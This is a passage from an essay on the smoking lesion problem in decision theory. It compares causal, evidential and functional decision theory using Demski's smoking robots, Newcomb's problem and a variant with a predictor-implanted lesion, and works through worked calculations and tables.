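Another commenter thought that CDT gets the second problem right, and retold it with a magic sword. In this version, some people are good and some are evil, and they may not know which they are. A good person who takes the sword will do heroic deeds, which good people value at +10, but an evil person who takes it will itch for life. A good person who doesn't know she is good, and believes that most people are evil, would be sensible to leave the sword alone. With the smoke-lovers' payoffs, she should take it only if she is more than 90% sure that she is good.

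This commenter accepts that a human could do better. Someone who imagines wielding the sword might feel a warm glow and conclude that she must be good, since an evil person wouldn't feel it. But that glow is a tickle, which the problem excludes. On this view, an EDT robot that smokes is using information about its utilities that leaks through its decision.

Refusing the sword seems reasonable for someone with so little information. But EDT smoke-lovers, if they smoke, end up with 10 each, while CDT smoke-lovers end up with nothing, and non-smoke-lovers do equally well under either theory. Which of these facts settles the matter depends on whether we are judging the robot's reasoning or choosing a design for it. We don't have to choose between these purposes in the first problem, because smoking is better for a smoke-lover by 10 whether or not the hunter is coming. The objection to EDT is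 therefore stronger than the objection to CDT.

### How badly built the agent has to be

Demski admits that the robots are "simply a bad agent design" and that he has no example without an obvious design flaw. He defends the design as a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, and as not a particularly bad model of one way people fail to know their own values.

A commenter tried to find a better-designed agent for which the theories differ. An agent may attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it starts out with a 50% chance of success. For a cost of 10, it can run a calculation that will change this estimate to either 1% or 99%. Attempting the mission without the calculation is worth −450. Running it, and going ahead only on a good result, is worth

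$$0.5 \times (0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 1000) - 10 = 34.5$$

so a CDT agent runs it. The commenter claimed that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip the calculation and go ahead anyway. If agents always calculate first, then attempting the mission is a sign that the result was good. Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the calculation. Given that fact, attempting the mission is no sign of a good result, so the agent calculates first. The commenter accepted this, and suggested that the example still showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories come apart.

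The robots don't have to be completely ignorant of their desires, however. Another commenter worked out the equilibrium of the first problem for any share $n$ of smoke-lovers and checked it with a short simulation. When $n$ is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke

$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{9n - 10n^2}$$

times as often as the tremble rate. When it is above 0.9, they smoke with probability $10 - 9/n$.

The same formulas apply to robots with partial self-knowledge. Give each epistemic module a reading of the robot's type that is right with probability $r$, with random errors. Among the robots whose reading is "smoke-lover", a share $r$ really are, so we can put $n = r$:

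| Accuracy of the reading | How often smoke-lovers with a correct reading smoke |
|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 1.5 times the tremble rate |
| 80% | 2.25 times the tremble rate |
| 95% | 53% of the time |
| 99% | 91% of the time |
| 100% | Always, apart from trembles |

At 80% accuracy, smoke-lovers still hardly ever smoke. The result therefore applies beyond robots with two sealed modules, which are an extreme case of a common failing. But the repair doesn't give critics of EDT a new kind of objection, because it depends on an agent who doesn't know what she wants, as Lewis's reply to the tickle defence does. It adds a description of a whole population of such agents, all following EDT, in which the evidence they respond to is real.

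### Demski's later posts

Demski first presented the robots as a case where "we really need CDT". Later in 2017, in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he argued that CDT and EDT agree for any agent with enough self-knowledge, and said the robots lack it.

The argument assumes that an agent chooses a nonzero probability for each of its acts, that it knows these probabilities when it evaluates the acts, and that nothing else directly influences the act. Knowing the probabilities therefore screens off the act from earlier causes, such as a lesion, so EDT and CDT assign the same values to the acts.

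This is a version of the tickle defence, as Demski says, but the agent needs to know only how likely it is to do each act, not why. In the smoking robots' equilibrium with 1% trembles, a smoke-lover smokes with probability 1.5% and the others with probability 1%. A robot that knew its own probability was 1.5% could infer from that alone that it was a smoke-lover. It would then expect the hunter whatever it did, so it would smoke.

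Demski noted that philosophers still distinguish the theories, for much the same reason as Lewis, but he doubted that advanced AI systems would have any fundamental barrier to introspection. He later added a note that he had become much less optimistic about the argument's general approach, because its framework can't represent the XOR blackmail problem. In that problem, an honest blackmailer with perfect foresight demands money only if either the agent's house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Once she receives the demand, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't remove any.

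Demski (2018) still defended the agreement between CDT and EDT in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, and said that the hardest remaining assumption to accept was that an agent's randomisation controls what it does. A lesion that caused careless slips would violate this assumption.

Other writers have also become warier of using the lesion against EDT. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* was written by someone who had used it that way and decided that a different example would probably be better. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to choosing a theory by whether it gives the intuitive verdict on such cases, and quotes Demski's post as an example. To say that an agent should smoke is to claim that she has good reasons to, so on his view the intuition can't support a theory until someone has stated those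 reasons and examined them separately.

The criticism is only partly fair to Demski, who did offer a reason for CDT, that it makes up for missing self-knowledge. But DiGiovanni's test is useful for comparing the two robot problems. One reason he finds compelling in itself is that an agent should prefer an act that would certainly cause better consequences. That supports smoking in the first problem, where a smoke-lover gains 10 whatever the hunter does, but not in the second, where a robot that doesn't know its type can't be certain that smoking would cause anything good. To count EDT's choice in the second problem as correct for a robot with so little information, we need another reason, that the robot may treat its own choice as evidence about its type. EDT smoke-lovers rely on the same reason when they pass up a harmless pleasure in the first problem.

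## Where preferences end and the decision algorithm begins

An engineer could open up two of the robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* and see how they differ, because their utilities and their calculations are in separate parts. Nobody can do this with a smoker. If a lesion changes her brain and she smokes more as a result, what would make it true that the lesion changed her preferences but not her way of deciding?

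### Two things that "preference" can mean

So far, "preferences" has meant an agent's utilities for outcomes, such as +10 for smoking and −100 for cancer. Decision theorists also use the word for her ranking of acts. Suppose two people have these utilities and accept the base figures, but one follows CDT and the other follows naive EDT. Both would most like to smoke and stay healthy, and would least like to abstain and get cancer. But the CDT follower ranks smoking above abstaining, and the EDT follower ranks it below. If preferences are rankings of acts, a lesion that switched someone from one of these theories to the other would change her preferences, so the lesion affecting decision rule would be one kind of lesion affecting preferences.

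The statistician Leonard Savage built his decision theory on rankings of acts. As Huttegger explains, Savage's agent can't control the state of the world, and each of her acts assigns a consequence to every state. She has preferences over acts but doesn't assign them probabilities. Her credences and utilities come from a *representation theorem*, which relates beliefs about states and desires for outcomes to preferences for acts, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*. If her ranking of acts meets certain conditions, she chooses as if she had particular credences and utilities and were maximising expected utility.

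In the smoking lesion problem, Savage's method treats a difference in decision rule as a difference in preference, because it allows for only one rule. Let the states be having the lesion and not having it. Smoking is better than abstaining in both states if the agent likes smoking, and worse in both if she dislikes it. So if she ranks abstaining higher, the method implies that she dislikes smoking, whatever her credences are. A naive EDT follower who values smoking at +10 but ranks abstaining higher would come out as valuing smoking at less than zero.

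In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent ranks them on one scale by how good it would be to learn that they were true. The two people agree on that scale even about the acts, since for each of them learning that she will smoke is worth −72 and learning that she will abstain is worth −18. The CDT follower would also be sorry to learn that she was about to smoke, but she doesn't choose by how good the news is. So switching decision rules changes her preferences if "preferences" means what she would choose, but not if it means Jeffrey's news values.

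According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains a person's choices. If so, a lesion could change either her judgements or how she acts on them. Others think a preference is just a disposition to choose, and the entry cites Thoma and Vredenburgh as recent defenders of that view, at least for empirical economics. On that view, any lesion that makes people choose to smoke changes their preferences, so it can't work by changing the decision algorithm instead.

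*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) quotes a passage from Joyce that distinguishes preferences from the decision algorithm. Joyce says that EDT and CDT share a core account of valuing but disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. On his account, a lesion that made an EDT follower switch to CDT would leave her wanting the same things and would change only which probabilities she used to pursue them.

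### Utilities as an input and utilities written in

The word "algorithm" is just as flexible as "preference". A programmer could write a program that reads an agent's utilities from a file and then applies EDT. If someone edits the file, the same program gives a different answer. Another programmer could write the +10 for smoking directly into the code. Changing it to −10 would then produce a different program, even though the two programmers' machines would behave just like each other both before and after the change.

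The decision rule can go in the file too. Let $u$ be the value of smoking, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between $P(L \mid \text{smoke})$ and $P(L \mid \text{abstain})$, which is 0.64 in the base figures. Both rules then fit a single formula. The agent smokes if

$$u > 100\,\lambda\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 for a CDT follower and 1 for a naive EDT follower. If $\lambda$ is an input, followers of both theories run the same program with different settings, and a lesion that affects the decision rule only changes a setting. At the other extreme, a programmer who wrote in all three numbers would have a program that always smokes or one that always abstains.

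This is a problem for the charge that the smoking lesion problem is ill-posed, which relies on the principle that people who run the same algorithm do the same thing. If utilities are an input, people who run the same algorithm can want different things, so a lesion that affects desire can still make them act differently. If utilities are part of the algorithm, the lesion can't do this, and the charge would seem to apply to it as well. If $\lambda$ is an input, the charge would fail even for a lesion that affects the decision rule. But moving a number from the code to a file can't make a decision problem well-posed. That depends on what we hold fixed when we ask the question. If we ask what an EDT follower would do, we fix her rule but leave her tastes open, whereas specifying that she values smoking at +10 fixes both.

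### The two procedures in FDT's model

Yudkowsky and Soares treat preferences both as an input to the decision function and as part of it. In general terms, they describe a decision function as a set of rules for taking beliefs and goals and selecting an action, which makes the goals an input. In their equations, the utilities are also an input, because they are inside the world-model that the function takes along with the agent's observations. But in discussing the smoking lesion, they say that an agent whose utilities might be different has two decision functions that she could be running, which makes the utilities part of the function.

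In their version, the lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. The agent, Fiona, follows FDT. If she has the lesion, her utility function is $\mathcal{U}_S$, which values smoking at \$1,000. If she doesn't, it is $\mathcal{U}_R$, which values smoking at −\$1. Either way, she values not dying of cancer at \$1,000,000. Her world-model uses one of these utility functions, so it is either $P_S$ or $P_R$, and her decision procedure is either $\text{FDT}(P_S, G)$ or $\text{FDT}(P_R, G)$. She can't tell by introspection which procedure she is running.

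$G$ is a graph of what depends on what. It contains the ordinary facts of the story, such as the lesion, cancer and her act, and also a node for the output of each procedure. If $s$ is the output of the procedure that likes smoking and $r$ is the output of the other, her act is

$$\text{Act} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if she has the lesion} \\ r & \text{if she does not} \end{cases}$$

The lesion works like a switch that connects one of the two procedures to her hand. It doesn't alter what either procedure outputs.

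Suppose Fiona has the lesion, so the procedure she runs includes a preference for smoking. She imagines that its output is "smoke", works out what would change as a result, and then does the same for "refrain". Her act depends on this output, but the lesion doesn't, because the arrow runs from the lesion to the act. Cancer depends on the lesion and on luck. Tumour growth doesn't involve running or predicting Fiona's procedure, so no arrow leads from the output to cancer.

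In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has a model of how Fiona decides, so her graph has arrows from her procedure's output to both her act and the prediction. A follower of EDT or CDT can turn a model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion by renaming the prediction "cancer" and making a few similar changes, but Fiona has to redraw her graph.

The forum entry *Smoking Lesion* summarizes FDT's reasoning as the claim that your decision procedure doesn't influence whether you get cancer. That is true of the procedure's output. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, *which* procedure Fiona runs is a perfect sign of the lesion, so finding out which one she runs would give her very bad news about her health.

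Let $p$ be her probability of having the lesion, and $q$ the probability that the other procedure outputs "smoke". Her two calculations are

$$\text{smoke: } p\,(10{,}000 + 1{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

$$\text{refrain: } p\,(10{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

Under FDT, smoking is better by \$1,000 multiplied by $p$, because this procedure's output makes a difference only if she has the lesion. A CDT follower, who imagines changing the act itself, would calculate an advantage of the full \$1,000. With the base figures, the margins are 5 for FDT and 10 for CDT, so both theories recommend smoking.

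The other procedure calculates that smoking is worse by $1-p$ dollars, so its output is to refrain, and the correct value of $q$ is zero. FDT agents therefore smoke if they have the lesion and refrain if they don't. Fiona smokes even though smoking is then conclusive evidence of the lesion.

Keeping the two outputs separate has a further benefit that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss. In one variant of the robot problem, smoking makes a smoke-lover badly ill unless the hunter destroys it first. A CDT smoke-lover, unsure of its type, values smoking at −40 and abstains. If it reasoned like Fiona, it would see that its procedure controls a robot only if that robot is a smoke-lover, in which case the hunter is coming. Smoking then gains 10 with probability one-half and changes nothing otherwise, so it is better by 5, as in the original robot problem. An FDT smoke-lover therefore smokes in both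 problems and is better off for doing so.

The two types of robot need separate output nodes because they don't do the same thing. If a modeller gave them a single node, on the grounds that they all follow FDT, setting it to "smoke" would make every robot smoke, and the smoke-lover would be back to −40. It makes no difference whether the modeller calls the separate nodes two procedures or one procedure with two possible inputs.

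The graph would look the same if the lesion affected the decision rule. The two nodes could stand for the outputs of CDT and naive EDT, with smoking worth +10 in both, and the lesion would again determine which output the agent acted on. So the shape of the graph can't show whether two procedures differ in their preferences or in their decision rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They argue that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so an EDT agent would have no correlation to worry about. This is nearly right, because although such a population would settle at a tie, like the robots, with these payoffs its smokers would be only about 0.1 percentage points more likely than its abstainers to have the lesion.

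### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a researcher watches someone smoke in the original problem. The smoker might follow CDT and value smoking at 10, or follow naive EDT and value it at 74, since EDT subtracts 64 for the bad news. Asking how much she would pay for the cigarette wouldn't distinguish the two, because she would answer 10 in both cases. Someone who abstains might likewise follow naive EDT and value smoking at 10, or follow CDT and value it at −54.

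The researcher can tell them apart by changing the strength of the link between smoking and the lesion. The table shows the most utility each person would give up to smoke. A negative figure means that she would smoke only if she received at least that much utility in return.

| Person | Difference of 0.64 | Difference of 0.30 | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, values smoking at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
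| Naive EDT, values smoking at 74 | 10 | 44 | 74 |
| CDT, values smoking at −54 | −54 | −54 | −54 |
| Naive EDT, values smoking at 10 | −54 | −20 | 10 |

Any two columns are enough to work out both a person's taste and her rule. If she came to enjoy smoking more, every figure in her row would rise by the same amount. If she changed her rule, the figures would change by different amounts, depending on the strength of the link. The last column shows the case Ahmed's argument depends on, in which people see no link between smoking and cancer.

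These tests assume that the person treats herself as a random member of the population. An EDT follower who knows her own desires and rule may think her smoking is no evidence about the lesion, whatever the population figures are. Her row would then match a CDT follower's. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs a problem where self-knowledge doesn't remove the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the XOR blackmail problem is one, because an EDT follower pays even with perfect self-knowledge, while a CDT follower refuses.

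Preferences could explain every choice made by a person who seems to follow naive EDT, but each problem would need its own unusual taste, whereas one decision rule would explain them all. In the smoking case, she might follow CDT and enjoy a cigarette less the more closely it is linked to cancer. If her enjoyment falls by exactly the right amount, her choices will match the EDT row in every column. This isn't absurd, since worry can spoil a pleasure. But it won't explain why she also pays the blackmailer or leaves a thousand dollars behind in Newcomb's problem.

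The smoker herself may not need any of these experiments. Steele and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that an agent has evidence observers lack about how she sees a decision problem, including evidence from introspection. If she values smoking at 74, its pleasure almost makes up for getting cancer. People misjudge their desires, but most smokers could probably tell that much pleasure from a mild enjoyment worth 10.

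### Is there a line?

The table gives a reason to think the distinction between preferences and decision rule is real. The two kinds of change have different effects on what a person would do in other situations, even if her brain has no separate parts for wanting and deciding.

The distinction is real, but some traits are hard to place on either side of it. One is the urgency to act that Eells included in his model of deliberation. In the earlier example of the independence dynamics, an EDT follower abstains if she stops after two rounds of thought and smokes if she goes on to a third. A lesion that made people more patient would therefore make them smoke more. Patience could be a preference, if she dislikes deliberating and weighs that against what she might learn. It could also be a fixed feature of her procedure, if she always stops after two rounds. Offering her a reward for thinking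 longer would help distinguish the two, but many people would probably respond to a large reward and not to a small one, so some cases would remain unclear.

A programmer can count the utilities as part of "the algorithm" or leave them out, and neither choice is wrong. But the line between the utilities and the rest of the program doesn't depend on that choice, because every figure in the table would stay the same either way.

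A third possibility is that only the agent's knowledge of herself matters, wherever the line falls. In the forum discussion *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis*, one participant argues that EDT can't take motives into account because the only available actions are "smoke" and "not smoke". The reply, as in the tickle defence, is that an agent can observe her own preferences. EDT allows her to know her motives, and it normally conditions on what she knows.

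The same reply is available to someone who can observe her decision rule. EDT uses her credences, and the calculation is the same whether the fact that screens off her act is about what she wants or how she decides. So what EDT recommends to one person depends on her self-knowledge. Whether the lesion changes her preferences or her decision algorithm matters only because it determines what she needs to know about herself.

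But the route matters when everyone has this self-knowledge. In the earlier examples of such populations, the correlation between smoking and cancer survives if the lesion affects desire, but disappears if it affects only the decision rule. A researcher could therefore tell the two routes apart in such a population by checking whether smokers still got cancer more often than everyone else.

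## What to do if the lesion works through the decision rule

An agent who can tell which decision rule she follows has no dilemma, because EDT and CDT both recommend smoking. Their recommendations differ for someone who can't tell. In the mixed population described earlier, 90% of people with the lesion follow CDT, compared with 10% of people without it, and the EDT followers abstain. If she has no idea which rule she follows, the expected value under EDT (ignoring trembles) is −80 for smoking and −10 for abstaining. Under CDT, smoking is still better by 10.

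### Neal's argument for smoking

Neal thinks she should smoke. Smoking would lead her to expect cancer only because she is unsure whether a common cause is present, and he thinks that sort of expectation is no reason to avoid an otherwise worthwhile act. Almost everybody accepts this when the lesion affects desire. Anyone who would smoke in that case but not when the lesion affects the decision rule needs to explain the difference.

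Neal supports this with his example of a world where people who reason well get cancer more often than people who reason badly. He wonders whether someone in that world could even coherently believe that she could avoid cancer by doing something she considers irrational. If smoking is the rational choice, abstaining because the lesion is associated with good reasoning looks like the same mistake.

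The comparison is less damaging to EDT than it seems, because an EDT follower wouldn't act foolishly in that world either. Suppose a gene causes cancer and also makes 90% of a person's decisions sound, compared with 70% for people without it. Someone who has made 90 sound decisions out of her last 100 can be practically certain that she has the gene. If she now does something foolish on purpose, she will still be more than 99.99% sure that she has it, so the act gives her almost no evidence that she lacks the gene. The lesion case is different because EDT and CDT agree about nearly all everyday decisions. Her past decisions are therefore almost no evidence of which theory she follows, while her choice about smoking can be strong evidence. The comparison also assumes that she already regards abstaining as irrational, which an EDT follower would dispute.

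Another argument that Neal discusses is harder to answer. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into Newcomb's opaque box. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the person choosing knows what the advice would be, since taking both boxes is better whatever the friend sees. In the smoking case, the friend could be a doctor who has seen the agent's brain scan. Whatever the scan shows, the doctor will hope the agent smokes. It would be strange for the agent to abstain against the wishes of the only person who knows all the facts.

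### The argument for abstaining

On the other side, abstainers do much better than smokers, averaging −10 against −80, and the smoker has no reason to think she is an exception. One-boxers make the same point about Newcomb's problem when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Neal's version for smokers is "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and Neal finds this answer just as reasonable when the lesion affects the decision rule as when it affects preferences.

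He is less sure about the smoker's other reply, that abstainers could have done better. Most abstainers don't have the lesion, and in his account they lack the clear-headedness that comes with it. They could have smoked only by reasoning unusually well for people like them.

A commenter in the forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion* strengthens the argument for abstaining by supposing a perfect correlation. Everyone who has ever smoked had the lesion and got cancer, and nobody who abstained had either, even among people who knew about the lesion. Smokers have always ended up with −90 and abstainers with 0. CDT still recommends smoking by a margin of 10, but it does so by comparing −90 with −100 and 10 with 0, and nobody has ever received −100 or 10. The commenter asks whether a person who chose not to smoke in this world would really expect to get cancer.

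Others in the discussion replied that with a perfect correlation the lesion has already settled the decision, so the agent may as well do whatever she feels like. But a lesion that works through the decision rule works *by means of* her deliberation. As the commenter pointed out, the laws of physics may settle every ordinary decision in the same way without making deliberation pointless.

So she does have a choice, and abstaining would be very good news, but that doesn't necessarily mean it would do her any good. The averages differ by 70 points because smokers have the lesion far more often, which lowers their average by 80, and enjoy their cigarettes, which raises it by 10. Abstaining didn't cause the 80-point advantage. If someone persuaded a hundred abstainers to smoke, they would gain 1,000 points of pleasure in total, with no additional cases of cancer.

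An EDT follower can accept all of this. She claims that she should choose the act that gives her the best expectations, not that abstaining prevents cancer. We can see the drawback of this policy in what she would do about a test for the lesion.

### A test for the lesion

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), the philosopher John Pollock defends a form of CDT by asking how Newcomb's predictor makes his predictions. As Neal recounts the argument, Pollock supposes that the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. The chooser can take a genetic test before deciding. Once she knows her variant, she knows what the predictor has put in the opaque box, and Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that she should then take both boxes. Since this holds for either result, he concludes that she should take both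 boxes even without the test, and that she shouldn't pay \$500 for it.

Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, because afterwards she already knows. An act can therefore be rational at one time and not at the other. Anyone who insists that a change in what her act is a sign of makes no practical difference, unless she also learns something about what it causes, is assuming that EDT is false.

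Neal applies the argument to a lesion that affects the decision rule. Suppose the agent can pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, and she does not value the knowledge for its own sake. Under CDT, she should not pay, since she will smoke anyway. Neal says that EDT seems to require her to pay for the test and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

Is this what EDT recommends? She will indeed smoke after either result. If $p$ is her probability of having the lesion before she acts, then the plan of testing and smoking is worth

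$$p \times (-90) + (1-p) \times 10 = 10 - 100p$$

before any fee. Abstaining without the test is worth −10, so she wants the test only if $p$ is below 0.2. But half the population has the lesion and she doesn't know her rule, so $p$ is 0.5 and the plan is worth −40. With the base figures, EDT tells her to turn down the test even if it is free.

The same thing happens in Pollock's example. He calculates that an informed person who takes both boxes will receive \$501,000 on average if the two variants are equally common. EDT values taking one box untested at \$900,000 if the predictor is right 90% of the time, so an EDT follower wouldn't pay \$500 to be tested.

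Neal's claim can still be true, because $p$ should be her probability of having the lesion *given that she buys the test*. CDT followers think the test is a waste of money, so if EDT followers usually buy it, buying it is a sign of following EDT and therefore of not having the lesion. Suppose every EDT follower offered the test buys it, while CDT followers buy it only 1% of the time, by mistake. Among buyers, the chance of having the lesion is then about 0.11, and testing and smoking is worth about −1. Since abstaining untested is never worth more than −10, under EDT she should pay a fee of up to about 9, as Neal says.

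If EDT followers buy the test only by mistake, and no more often than CDT followers do, buying it is not evidence either way, so $p$ stays at 0.5 and she declines. She switches to buying when EDT followers buy the test about seven times as often as CDT followers, or slightly more often if there is a fee. The story doesn't specify which pattern holds. Neal stipulates that offers of this kind must be rare, so the agent may have no statistics about them.

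EDT looks odd under both patterns. If others like her buy the test, she pays for a result that can't change what she will do. If they don't, and $p$ is 0.5, she should be willing to give up as much as 30 points to stop a doctor from telling her the result, since hearing it would take her from −10 to an average of −40. Her chance of cancer would be the same whether or not she heard it. Giving up that much to stay ignorant is worse than wasting a small fee, which is the behaviour Neal objects to.

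Ahmed's reply shows that this behaviour is consistent. The agent can know that she would smoke after any result and still prefer to abstain without one, because she has different evidence in the two problems. But being consistent doesn't make it sensible to pay to avoid learning the result.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) caution against concluding from Newcomb's problem alone that EDT mismanages the news, because the right answer to that problem is still controversial and other theories, such as FDT, also recommend taking one box without managing the news as EDT does. Neither reason helps EDT much with the lesion. Hardly anyone disputes whether to smoke in the usual version, and FDT recommends smoking even when the lesion affects the decision rule. So smoking is the better choice when the lesion changes the rule and causes cancer by ordinary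 biology.

### A lesion implanted by a predictor

In a variant of the case, the lesion comes from a predictor. He examines everyone at the age of eighteen and works out what each person's decision rule will recommend when she has to decide whether to smoke. He is right 90% of the time. He implants a lesion in everyone he expects to smoke, and the lesion later causes cancer but has no effect on how anyone thinks. The agent is now thirty and knows all this.

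The chance of having the lesion is again 0.9 for smokers and 0.1 for abstainers. EDT again assigns −80 to smoking and −10 to abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because the predictor acted twelve years ago and abstaining now won't remove the lesion.

FDT distinguishes the two cases. An FDT follower smokes if the lesion is biological, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what her procedure outputs. If the lesion is implanted, her act and the predictor's model of her procedure both depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. They call this *subjunctive dependence*. When she imagines that her procedure outputs "refrain", she must also imagine that the predictor foresaw this and probably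 didn't implant the lesion, so she refrains.

The difference is easy to see in a town of 1,000 people:

| | Everyone smokes | Everyone abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Biological lesion | 500 cancers, average −40 | 500 cancers, average −50 |
| Implanted lesion | 900 cancers, average −80 | 100 cancers, average −10 |

What people decide has a very large effect on the number of implanted lesions and none on the number of biological ones, even though no individual's cigarette causes a lesion in either case.

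A CDT follower can also tell the difference if someone asks her early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an experiment in which a CDT follower can bind herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem and not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She accepts the first offer, because binding herself will influence the prediction, and rejects the second. By the same reasoning, a seventeen-year-old CDT follower would give up as much as 70 points for a device that stopped her from ever smoking if the predictor was going to examine her the next year. If the lesion were biological, she would want at least 10 points in compensation for accepting the device. At thirty, without the device, she smokes in both cases.

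Self-knowledge also affects the two cases differently. If the lesion is biological, an agent learns nothing more about it from her act once she knows she follows EDT. If a predictor implanted the lesion, she also has to know what EDT recommends, because that is what the predictor was trying to work out. She doesn't know this until she has finished deliberating, so until then abstaining is still good news and EDT still favours it.

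### Lesions that are partly like predictions

The forum essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere physical cause. Suppose a physical process S makes people likely to take one box and also leads to money being in the box. The essay argues that FDT would probably recommend taking both boxes if S does both directly, but one box if S leads to the money only because another agent examines S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and fills her box. The essay questions why it should matter so much that the influence passes through an agent, who may barely understand what he is doing.

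Even under FDT, it shouldn't matter merely that the causal path from a condition to cancer passes through another agent. Suppose a condition makes people follow CDT, and an official with a scanner implants a cancer-causing lesion in everyone who has the condition. If he follows a fixed rule and doesn't consider what they will decide, the same people would get cancer whatever their decision procedures recommended. An FDT follower would therefore smoke, just as she would if the condition caused cancer by itself.

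The same goes for a device that a commenter in *The Smoking Lesion* invented for Newcomb's problem. A being called Omega either puts the million in the box or leaves it out, and also puts in a device that subtly influences the person's brain so that she makes the matching choice. The commenter thought this was exactly the same as the smoking lesion. Although a clever being set it up, it does resemble a biological lesion that affects the decision rule, because Omega settles who gets the prize before anyone's reasoning plays a part. A device that produces a decision is therefore different from a lesion that someone implants because he foresees the decision.

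Some cases fall in between. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, another forum discussion, describes an Omega who looks only at people's DNA and withholds the million from anyone with a "two-boxing gene". One commenter, using updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, argued that the right choice depends on how Omega came to look at that gene. If Omega picked a gene at random and it happened to be common among two-boxers, people who reason alike can't change who gets the million, so they should take both boxes. If Omega searched for the gene that best distinguishes two-boxers, their shared decision could change which gene that is, so they should take one. The usual smoking lesion story doesn't involve such a search.

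The person who posed the problem wasn't persuaded, and pointed out that Omega always reads the two-boxing gene just as the body always reads the gene that causes disease. But the commenter's distinction gives FDT a usable test for any lesion, which is whether different people would have it if the agent's procedure had a different output. The answer is no for the official with the fixed rule and yes for the predictor. An official who updates his rule every ten years, so that it keeps picking out smokers, is closer to the predictor.

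This doesn't fully answer the essay's objection. FDT has no settled account of what would have been different if a procedure had produced a different output, and according to the essay, there may not always be a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. In the essay's example, a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that ours shows without one. It might be computing something different, or its makers might use the sign the other way round. FDT may give no definite answer for the official who half understands what he is doing.

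### Is the implanted lesion Newcomb's problem?

If the predictor models each person's decision rule, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Abstaining corresponds to taking one box, being free of the lesion to finding the million, and the pleasure of smoking to the extra thousand dollars. Only the payoff ratios differ, since health is worth ten times as much as the pleasure of smoking, while the million is worth a thousand times as much as the thousand. EDT therefore recommends abstaining only if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, compared with 50.05% for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

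The comparison doesn't show that the biological lesion is also Newcomb's problem. EDT and CDT treat the two alike when the agent doesn't know her rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares report Allan Gibbard and William Harper's argument that a rational agent must either smoke and take both boxes or do neither. FDT followers can consistently smoke and take one box because they look at whether the prize depends on what their procedure outputs.

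Neal makes a similar distinction, although he defends CDT. He argues that "Newcomb's problem" covers two different situations. In one, the predictor sorts people into categories and uses statistics about how each category has chosen. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor there might predict well just by knowing who eats spaghetti. Neal compares this to the biological lesion, with many obscure common causes instead of one, and thinks people should take both boxes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT must agree, since a predictor who knows only someone's nationality isn't modelling their decision procedure.

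In Neal's other situation, the predictor simulates a person's thoughts in such detail that the simulation is conscious. The person deciding can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her decision causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, provided the simulated person cares what happens to the real one.

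The same reasoning applies to a predictor who simulates the smoking decision and implants a lesion if the simulated person smokes. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated gains 10 from smoking if she is real, and costs the real person 100 if she isn't:

$$U(\text{smoke}) - U(\text{abstain}) = 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$$

CDT now recommends abstaining, which is an exception to the claim that CDT followers smoke regardless of who put the lesion there. This exception depends on the functionalist view of consciousness that Neal assumes, on which a good enough simulation of a person has its own experiences. If the predictor can work out what the agent's rule recommends without creating anyone who might be the agent, CDT recommends smoking again, while FDT still recommends abstaining.

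The town with 900 cancers gives people a good reason to want to be abstainers before this last kind of predictor examines them. A thirty-year-old either has the lesion already or never will, and it is less clear whether the town gives her a reason to abstain. Philosophers have been arguing about that question since 1969 in the form of Newcomb's problem, and it is no easier to answer when the stake is a tumour instead of money.
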